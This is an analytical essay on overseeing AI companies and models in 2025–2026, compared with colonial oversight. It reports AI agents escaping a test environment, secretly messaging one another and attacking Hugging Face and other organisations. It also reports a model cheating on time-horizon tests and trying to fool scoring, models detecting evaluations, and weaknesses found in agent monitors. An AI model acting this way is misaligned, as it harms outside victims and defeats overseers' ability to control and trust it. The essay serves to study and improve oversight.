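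Another approach is to let an AI system decide the cases it is sure about and give people the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 AI-written sentences that might contain factual errors. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

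Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the checker's search results and quotations. Showing them the checker's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Evidence therefore helped the raters more than conclusions did at first, but as they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results from a wider test, which used questions on science, long documents, facts and deception, with more than 420 human raters. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and dividing the work between the model and people raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

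Xu and colleagues also tested decomposition on the questions where the model was least confident. Splitting the question raised people's accuracy by 25 points on long stories and 10 on factual searches, though each group had only about 30 questions. It did not help them detect deception. A conversation is easy to divide by topic, but an attempt to deceive may be visible only when the conversation is read as a whole. If larger tests confirm this result, decomposition will be least useful for detecting deception, one of the faults overseers most want to find.

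### Known answers and sincere judges

Researchers can count how many judges were fooled only if they know the right answer, which is why so many of these tests use mathematics, code and questions with two possible answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in real use, where the steps of a long task often have no answer that anyone can check. A debate about how much risk a hospital's patients should bear has no right answer to score it against, as Dahl's objection to rule by experts would suggest.

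The experiments also give both sides equally able advocates, but the tenants in Mill's account of India had no advocates in London. A company that uses debate to supervise its model would own both debaters and choose the questions, so a harm that the company had not thought of or did not want to discuss might never be debated.

The overseers in these experiments were trying to find the truth, and nobody gained if they failed. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke but often reported falsely when the factories hired them, so a test of their skill would not have revealed the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the capacity to oversee from the oversight an organisation achieves, since capacity can go unused because of cost or negligence. Counting the hours people spend reviewing a model's work does not show how much oversight they achieve either. *Looks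 Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with AI agents, separates how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the fault the researchers had planted.

Many colonial overseers were under pressure from their employers, but a district officer was seldom less intelligent than the landholder he supervised. The colonial record therefore provides little evidence of what happens when the powerful actor is far more skilled than anyone who checks it. The AI experiments include this skill gap but not the pressure from employers, so an overseer who faces both would probably succeed less often than the overseers in the experiments.

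Researchers could test how pressure from developers affects evaluators without waiting for a real failure. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, so an experimenter could ask human evaluators to examine some of them. For each model, the experimenter would randomly assign either a developer that wanted a quick release or an outside fund to choose and pay the evaluator. The same evaluators would work under both arrangements, as the audit firms did in Gujarat. Any faults they missed only when the developer was paying would be due to capture, while faults they missed under both arrangements would show how hard the models are to judge.

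## How the oversight of AI companies has worked in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders who examine AI companies face both problems, because the systems may be too complicated for them to judge and the companies decide how much they can see. By late 2026, some of these evaluators had published enough about their work to show what they had learned, when they learned it and whether anyone acted on it.

### Who watches the companies, and who pays

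The large AI companies employ their own safety researchers and security staff. These people see more than anyone outside, but they work for the company's leadership, which can overrule them.

One of the main outside evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control.

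Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test models before release. They can do this because the companies allow it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that a company has no obligation to listen to them. Regulators and public prosecutors can demand documents or sue, usually after something has gone wrong.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment from the companies it examines, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR raised around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. No AI company can therefore threaten to cut METR's fee, but any of them can stop inviting METR to examine it.

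Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, looks less independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a firm that could sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

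There has been more argument over what reviewers can publish than over payment. Anthropic and OpenAI sought extensive control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That fear had some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

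In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the results. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for secrets, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". Some later agreements gave the company less power.

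| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator could see | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | One model, including its written reasoning, over an online connection | Anything that depended on private information |
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Records of about 1,300 agents, and conversations with nine researchers | Any private information except the scope and terms of the work |
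| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but not customer data or model designs | Narrowly defined details, and METR can dispute the cuts in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential details, and anything staff said that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |

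NDTV reports that six METR employees now have company hardware and office space at Anthropic. Apollo, another evaluator, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

### How capable was GPT-5.6 Sol?

In its June test, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

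METR normally counts a cheat as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheats as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding cheats gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts the cheats as failures, 60% if it counts them as successes, and 43% if it leaves them out. The model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are within its horizon only if the cheats count as successes.

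METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, reasonably, that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. But once its own measurement had failed, METR depended on the company's figures, much as the League's Commission had depended on the governments' reports.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported cases in which the model tried to conceal misconduct. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably notice anything worse, and published this view on 26 June. The next day, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents misusing an internal system during a test, and the staff on duty let the test continue.

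METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models in use inside the company, which is separate from its monitoring of models under test. METR had also warned that no one could tell whether models were learning to evade the monitors without deep access to OpenAI's systems. Even so, a reader of METR's report in June would probably have felt safer than the facts justified.

AISI had a different problem with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Even skilled evaluators can't confirm that the final safeguards work by testing an earlier version.

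### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials.

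The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June followed. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Security testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet grasped that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

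Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI discovered from this that it was the attacker, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

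The information gap in this case was partly inside the company. Staff who noticed the warnings did not stop the tests, and the people with the authority to respond did not understand what the warnings meant. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are one side's claims in a new lawsuit, and an honest misjudgement could explain the decision of 27 June equally well.

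OpenAI's investigation also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one case, an agent got credit for solving a task after copying the answer. OpenAI's training was therefore partly reinforcing the behaviour that its security staff were trying to contain.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a description of what outsiders would need in order to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, the main items were the ability to run every model involved, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’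 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The team could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, and the team did not study how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the attack, so METR could judge the agents but not OpenAI.

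The most damaging facts about the missed warnings come from OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. It also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check it, so readers can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI's list of warnings is complete.

METR still learned a lot about the agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. News reports had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

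At first OpenAI gave the team about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR's drafts noted the gaps, and OpenAI twice invited the team back and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR had no power to demand these records, but it could describe what was missing, and OpenAI evidently preferred a more complete report.

Three people could not read that much material, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. These AI analysts made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR expected that other errors remained and could not rule out that the analysts had lied. The laboratory studies of chained oversight assumed that a system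 that passes its check will then oversee honestly, but the investigators could only spot-check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had done so.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Gujarat trial stopped factories from both choosing and paying their auditors, whereas METR's refusal of fees deals only with payment.

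Outsiders later examined the safeguards more closely. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, as had a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

### Three organisations and an Australian health portal

Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests run with an outside contractor. A configuration error had let the models reach real companies. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the faulty tests went back to April and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Axios reported that Meta also acknowledged a case of its models hacking real systems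 during testing.

The public thus heard about Anthropic's faulty tests at least three months after they began. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their records or admit what they already knew, though it could be a coincidence. The case shows that contractors who help test dangerous systems need oversight too, since a mistake in setting up a test can harm people who don't know about the test.

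In August OpenAI learned that its agents had gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government in September. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that companies admitted after the Hugging Face attack.

Hugging Face had its own security engineers, noticed the intruder and disclosed the intrusion publicly. Medicare patients could not have done this, and their government apparently also had to wait for OpenAI to tell it. The delay would have mattered more if the patients had needed quick protection.

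A legal duty to report incidents could shorten such delays, but it may leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July attack. OpenAI had built that model for internal research and did not intend to release it, yet it harmed an outside company.

### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

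Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR, an outside organization, has reviewed several of them. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly identified a small error in the February report, which had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do such research in key areas. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material that ordinary readers did not have, including five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

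METR then spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 on its own index of test scores. METR's figure on that index was higher, at 1.9, because METR could include unreleased models.

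METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version stated that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a best estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but also described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

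METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Only someone with inside access could have compared the two versions, so in this case inspection gave the public information it could not otherwise have had. But the review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it discussed.

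Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning about the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

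McCandlish may be right about the risk, but the same details are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and readers can't tell which reason led to a particular cut. Anthropic made these redactions under an agreement that let it remove any non-public information, so they don't show what it would remove under the narrower terms it announced in October.

### When companies stopped and when they carried on

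Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when METR's report came out. In February it had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy removes the promise when it would be most useful, because companies are under the most pressure to take risks when their rivals are close behind. There is still a serious argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones.

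In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Less than two months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's own pace had roughly doubled. Most of the period it measured came before Amodei's appeal, so the finding doesn't show that he was insincere.

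OpenAI has stopped work more visibly. In August it paused some training for two weeks and delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. In September it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

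The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company's own overseers can sometimes stop a valuable product, since no outside body is known to have ordered it. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Prosecutors were already asking for its records, and few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI can also lose money if a model escapes control, so caution was partly in its financial interest, whereas the treasury in the earlier village example lost money if its officer proved that the rent was too high.

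A harder test would be a product that customers liked and that put only people who don't use it at risk. OpenAI also still decides when its pauses end, without needing any outsider's agreement. It has said it will resume training when it is confident in additional safeguards.

### A voluntary accord and two state prosecutors

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press (2026) reported the signing under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

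The accord may still have had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and another evaluator, Transluce, and described the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. But he argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September, which was to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement did not mention that promise. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord's weaker commitment gave OpenAI a respectable way to do less than Altman had promised.

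State governments have gone further. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and Axios reports that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. California's lawsuit followed in November. METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on its investigation, but a court can order a company to produce records and can penalise the company if it loses the case.

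Voters in Alabama and California elect their attorneys general, so some of the people affected have an indirect influence over the company that METR's reports do not give them. Australians who rely on Medicare cannot vote in either state. The attorneys general usually act after the harm has happened, and they will need experts to interpret the records they obtain.

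## Proposals for expert oversight of AI, tested against the colonial record

California's lawsuit treats OpenAI much as Burke treated the East India Company, as a private business that must answer for what it did to strangers. Some writers instead compare AI systems themselves to colonial rulers or to the officials who served an emperor. These comparisons raise different worries, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

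### Companies that came to govern

In a 2025 essay excerpted in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares AI companies with the East India Company. The Company's 1600 charter let it trade, negotiate with local rulers and defend its business, and by 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes. Stanger sees the same expansion of power, but much faster, in Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE started in early 2025 with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her warning that democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

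Stanger says the Company's rise was so gradual that few people noticed it. But the Company won Bengal in battle, and Parliament was inquiring into its affairs within two years of the tax grant. DOGE also fits poorly with her account of a company outgrowing its government, because the president gave it access and Musk left the government within months. It is better evidence of what a government may give a friendly businessman.

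The historian William Dalrymple focuses more on the Company's influence at home. In an essay that DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, he says that about 40% of members of Parliament held its shares. He compares this with the $36 million that the biggest technology firms spent lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2025. He concedes that these firms have no standing armies, while the Company had about 200,000 soldiers by 1803. According to Common Dreams, he thinks lawmakers today are in a strikingly similar position to the Parliament that finally clamped down on the Company.

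This comparison is useful because it draws attention to what the centre stands to gain from the powerful actor. But a state can control a company without anyone else benefiting. When Parliament took India from the East India Company, it gave Indians no power over their rulers, and three great famines followed under the Crown. A government could likewise take control of an AI company and use its models for surveillance or war.

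### Humanity as the weaker people

People who fear superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any human at almost everything, often compare the AI to conquerors and humanity to the conquered. The online essay *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* examines what the weaker side could have done. Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica (Aztecs), did not know who the Spaniards were, how many would follow or how their weapons worked. He also could not know that Cortés was acting without his king's approval, which meant that a later expedition might have behaved differently.

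The essay advises a weaker people to stay united, quickly copy the stronger side's technology, learn the stronger side's language and factions, and make itself more valuable as a trading partner than as a victim. It should also show that it can harm the stronger side's interests, preferably without violence that invites revenge. The Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, allied with Cortés and later received exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms.

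A commenter thought allying early was plainly the best strategy, but the reply was that it looks obvious only in hindsight, because the Spaniards' aims and their respect for legal forms were hard to see at the time. The Tlaxcala's reward also depended on a common enemy. If every people had offered Cortés an alliance, he would have had much less reason to reward any of them.

On this comparison, leverage matters more than good overseers. But humans can still decide whether to build a more capable AI system and can examine it before deploying it, while the Mexica had no such choice about the Spaniards and could not test Cortés before he landed.

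The comparison may also understate the gap. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who have to serve ants. In one scenario, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. In another, they may take only actions that ants could recognise, so they lead infected ants away but cannot use a fungicide, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of human experts decides what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and concludes that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

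That council resembles Mill's permanent body, except that the ants can't tell the council when it is wrong. Colonial subjects could tell their rulers, as the Samoan petitioners did. Colonial rulers were expressing a prejudice when they claimed, as they often did, that their subjects could not understand their own interests. The colonial record therefore contains no example of the gap Conitzer describes, and can't show whether expert trustees would do any better where such a gap exists.

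### Officials who prepare the decision

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems with the administrators of imperial China. An emperor kept the right to decide, but real power could pass to the people who chose what he read and drafted his replies. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all decisions for himself. Nobody could handle all the documents alone, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one for the emperor to approve. Rejecting a draft meant working out another reply, so he usually approved it.

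Suppose an AI system drafts 60 decisions a day for a minister. She needs one minute to approve a draft and 30 minutes to check it properly. In an eight-hour day she can check 14, and the system in effect decides the other 46. If the system also summarises the evidence, her checks may miss whatever it left out. METR's investigators faced a similar problem at OpenAI, where an AI system read most of the records for them.

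Niu also runs a statistical test on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's score on an index of online public services rose by a tenth of the index's range, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the next year was about ten percentage points lower. Niu suggests that smooth administration may hide failures, but accepts that it may also prevent them. The evidence is weak because the main estimate rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and because the index measures how far governments have put their services online, not how much they rely on AI.

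The historical argument is stronger, but it is about the emperor losing power to his staff. It hardly mentions the peasants, and an emperor who regained his power would not have answered to them either. One of Niu's remedies does apply to AI companies: a safety body, separate from the people selling the product, that can block a release and has done so before. One way to judge an evaluator's independence is to ask how many releases it has delayed.

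### Where AI differs from a governor

A developer can make a thousand copies of a model and offer each one something like a bribe, which London could not do with a governor. If the model misbehaves in one situation out of 500, 1,000 independent trials have an 86% chance of catching it at least once. But the test works only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is unobserved could pass all 1,000 trials. Copying a model also copies any fault it has.

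Developers can retrain a model, whereas London could only recall a governor or give him new instructions. LaCroix (2026) goes further in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, arguing that human agents have values of their own, while an AI system has only the objectives that people program into it. This overstates the difference, because developers reward behaviour in training without fully knowing what the model learns from it. OpenAI, for example, discovered that its agents had picked up the habit of getting around obstacles. LaCroix does accept that nobody can specify an objective completely. The developer also controls retraining, and may use it to make the model more obedient to the company without making it better for anyone else.

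These differences apply to AI models, not to the companies that build them. Overseers can't run a thousand tests on copies of a company or use training to change what its shareholders want, so the colonial evidence about supervising companies is more relevant to overseeing AI companies than to overseeing models.

AI overseers may also belong to the public they protect. An evaluator may need treatment at a hospital whose computers the model could attack, and can vote for the legislators who regulate the company. A British district officer would never have to pay the rents he set. But an evaluator in California probably has more friends at the company than in Manila, and shares fewer risks with a clerk there whose job the model may replace.

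### Must people understand whoever rules them?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government rely on the rarely stated assumption that the rulers and the ruled have roughly similar minds. Citizens can't accept a government's reasons unless they can follow them, and they can't contest an arbitrary decision unless they can tell that it is arbitrary.

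Rost applies six tests to any proposal to give an AI system governing power:

- Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions?
- Must it answer for its conduct and face penalties?
- Can people correct it or shut it down?
- Can the governed contest what it does?
- Does it hold only the powers that lower levels of government can't use effectively?
- Can the rest of the system survive its failure?

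His test case is an imagined superintelligence with a limited mandate, a human override and periodic renewal. Even assuming that it tries to do its job, he finds structural failures on four of the six tests. He thinks better institutions might limit its scope and stop everything from depending on one system. But he sees no existing theory of how people could accept reasons they can't follow, or contest a ruler that always outthinks them.

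Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that nobody could follow. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its developer kept the method secret, but a statistician could understand it if the developer disclosed it. Disclosure would not help with a system whose reasoning no human could follow.

He also argues that a large enough gap makes separate safeguards fail together. If three independent safeguards each miss a given abuse 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the same people understanding the same system, and those people don't, the chance that all three miss it could be as high as 20%.

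An obvious objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into the test, because he applies standards that require understanding to something he has defined as beyond understanding. He replies that the test is fair because the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks. Those results show that the framework can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed the two most important tests. His better reply is that the failure may reveal a limit of the theories as much as a fault in the AI.

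The tests may also require more understanding than people need. A person can check the answer to a hard puzzle without knowing how anyone found it, and patients judge surgeons partly by their results. Rost allows for this and suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge outcomes. But he warns that a superior system could shape the measures people use to judge it. That danger is much greater for a twenty-year economic plan than for a mathematical proof.

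Rost claims that nobody has examined the assumption of similar minds because it has always held. Mill and other defenders of empire denied that Europeans and the people they ruled had similar minds. They were wrong, but the denial helped them justify unaccountable power. Anyone who now says that the public can't understand AI policy should have to prove it.

Safeguards can also fail together even when overseers are as capable as those they oversee. The League's safeguards failed this way because they all depended on the ruling governments. AI oversight has the same weakness if a company controls what an evaluator can access and publish and also decides whether to release the model, even if the evaluator understands the model perfectly.

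Rost's companion paper supports this point, perhaps more than he intends. In it, he rates existing arrangements for governing AI, including the use of COMPAS in sentencing. The tool predicted reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers did, so its overseers faced almost no capability gap. Rost still finds that defendants had too little power to contest its use. The ratings are his alone, and he says he can't separate the effects of capable AI from those of weak institutions using his six cases. For present systems, weak institutions seem to explain at least as much as AI capability does.

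### Who would hold which power?

The main proposals would have people oversee AI companies or change how those companies make decisions, and none would make an AI system a ruler.

| Proposal | Who chooses the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer may see | Who can stop the company | What say affected people have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Donors, in METR's case | At most, roughly what the company's risk staff see | The company | They can read what the evaluator publishes |
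| Mandatory audits | The company, unless the law assigns an auditor | The company, unless the law creates a fund | Whatever the law lists | A regulator or court, if the law allows it | They vote for the legislature |
| Registered auditors (California AB 1405) | The company, from auditors enrolled with the state | Usually the company | Whatever the audit covers | Nobody under the bill | They can report an auditor's misconduct |
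| Independent verifiers (California SB 813) | The state approves verifiers, and the company picks one | Usually the company | Whatever the verifier requires | Nobody, though a verifier can refuse a certificate | Less power to sue, under the original bill |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | Taxpayers | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission | Europeans vote for the Parliament |
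| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Trustees may not own Anthropic shares | Company information and notice of major decisions | Directors whom the trustees elect | None |
| Public panels | The organiser | A company or government | Usually what the organiser provides | Nobody | They advise |

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei appealed for a slowdown and called for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators in. Supporters can point out that letting them in needs no new law, and that only someone inside a company can compare its private estimates with its public ones.

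The closest colonial equivalent was the British Resident, an official who lived at an Indian prince's court and reported to the governor-general. Hyderabad shows how this access could go wrong. In the 1810s a bank, William Palmer and Company, lent the prince's government large sums at very high interest. The Resident, Henry Russell, supported the bank, and many people suspected he secretly owned a share in it. His successor, Charles Metcalfe, arrived in 1820 and exposed the damage the loans were doing. The governor-general, whose ward had married one of the bank's partners, resisted him.

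Metcalfe had the same access as Russell but no friendly ties to the bank to protect. Rotating the overseers inside an AI company might help for the same reason, although each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

Embedded evaluators lack the power that Residents had. A Resident spoke for a government that could depose the prince, while an evaluator can only report or leave. Residents also served British interests first and the prince's subjects second, if at all. Critics of embedding evaluators worry that the company gains a good reputation from their presence without giving up control over any decision. An agreement that let the evaluator delay a release for a fixed period could address this concern, but an outside body would have to enforce it once a delay became expensive.

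### Compulsory audits

If an evaluator needs a company's invitation, the company can withdraw it. Mandatory audits, the approach associated with Illinois' SB 315, remove that threat because the company must give some auditor access.

Britain tried compulsory outside inspection in 1822, when pressure in Parliament led the government to send commissioners to the Cape, Mauritius and Ceylon. They spent years taking evidence and receiving petitions. In Ceylon, William Colebrooke recommended ending the labour that people owed the government, and it was soon abolished. But in 1848, long after the commissioners had left, the colony ordered men to work on the roads for six days a year or pay a tax. A single inspection can lead to a reform without preventing its later erosion, which is a good argument for repeated audits.

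The government chose those commissioners, and the governors had no say. A company that must accept an audit may still choose its auditor, and the same arrangement made the reports in Gujarat so unreliable. Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder for AI because few organisations can do the work. With five evaluators and five companies, each evaluator would draw any given company once every five years on average, and so would have reason to stay on good terms with all five.

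But AI auditors could be easier to check than the auditors in Gujarat. A regulator could have a second evaluator test the same model, or give evaluators a model with a known fault, without telling them about it, and see who finds it.

Critics argue that AI auditing has no settled standards, so a compulsory audit may confirm only that the company followed its own procedures. This is a serious problem because a company could use a clean audit of its paperwork to defend a dangerous model. Supporters can reply that standards in other fields developed partly because the law required audits. State laws also face opposition from President Trump, who has issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. Dalrymple counts that order among the returns on the industry's political spending.

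### Registered auditors and certified models

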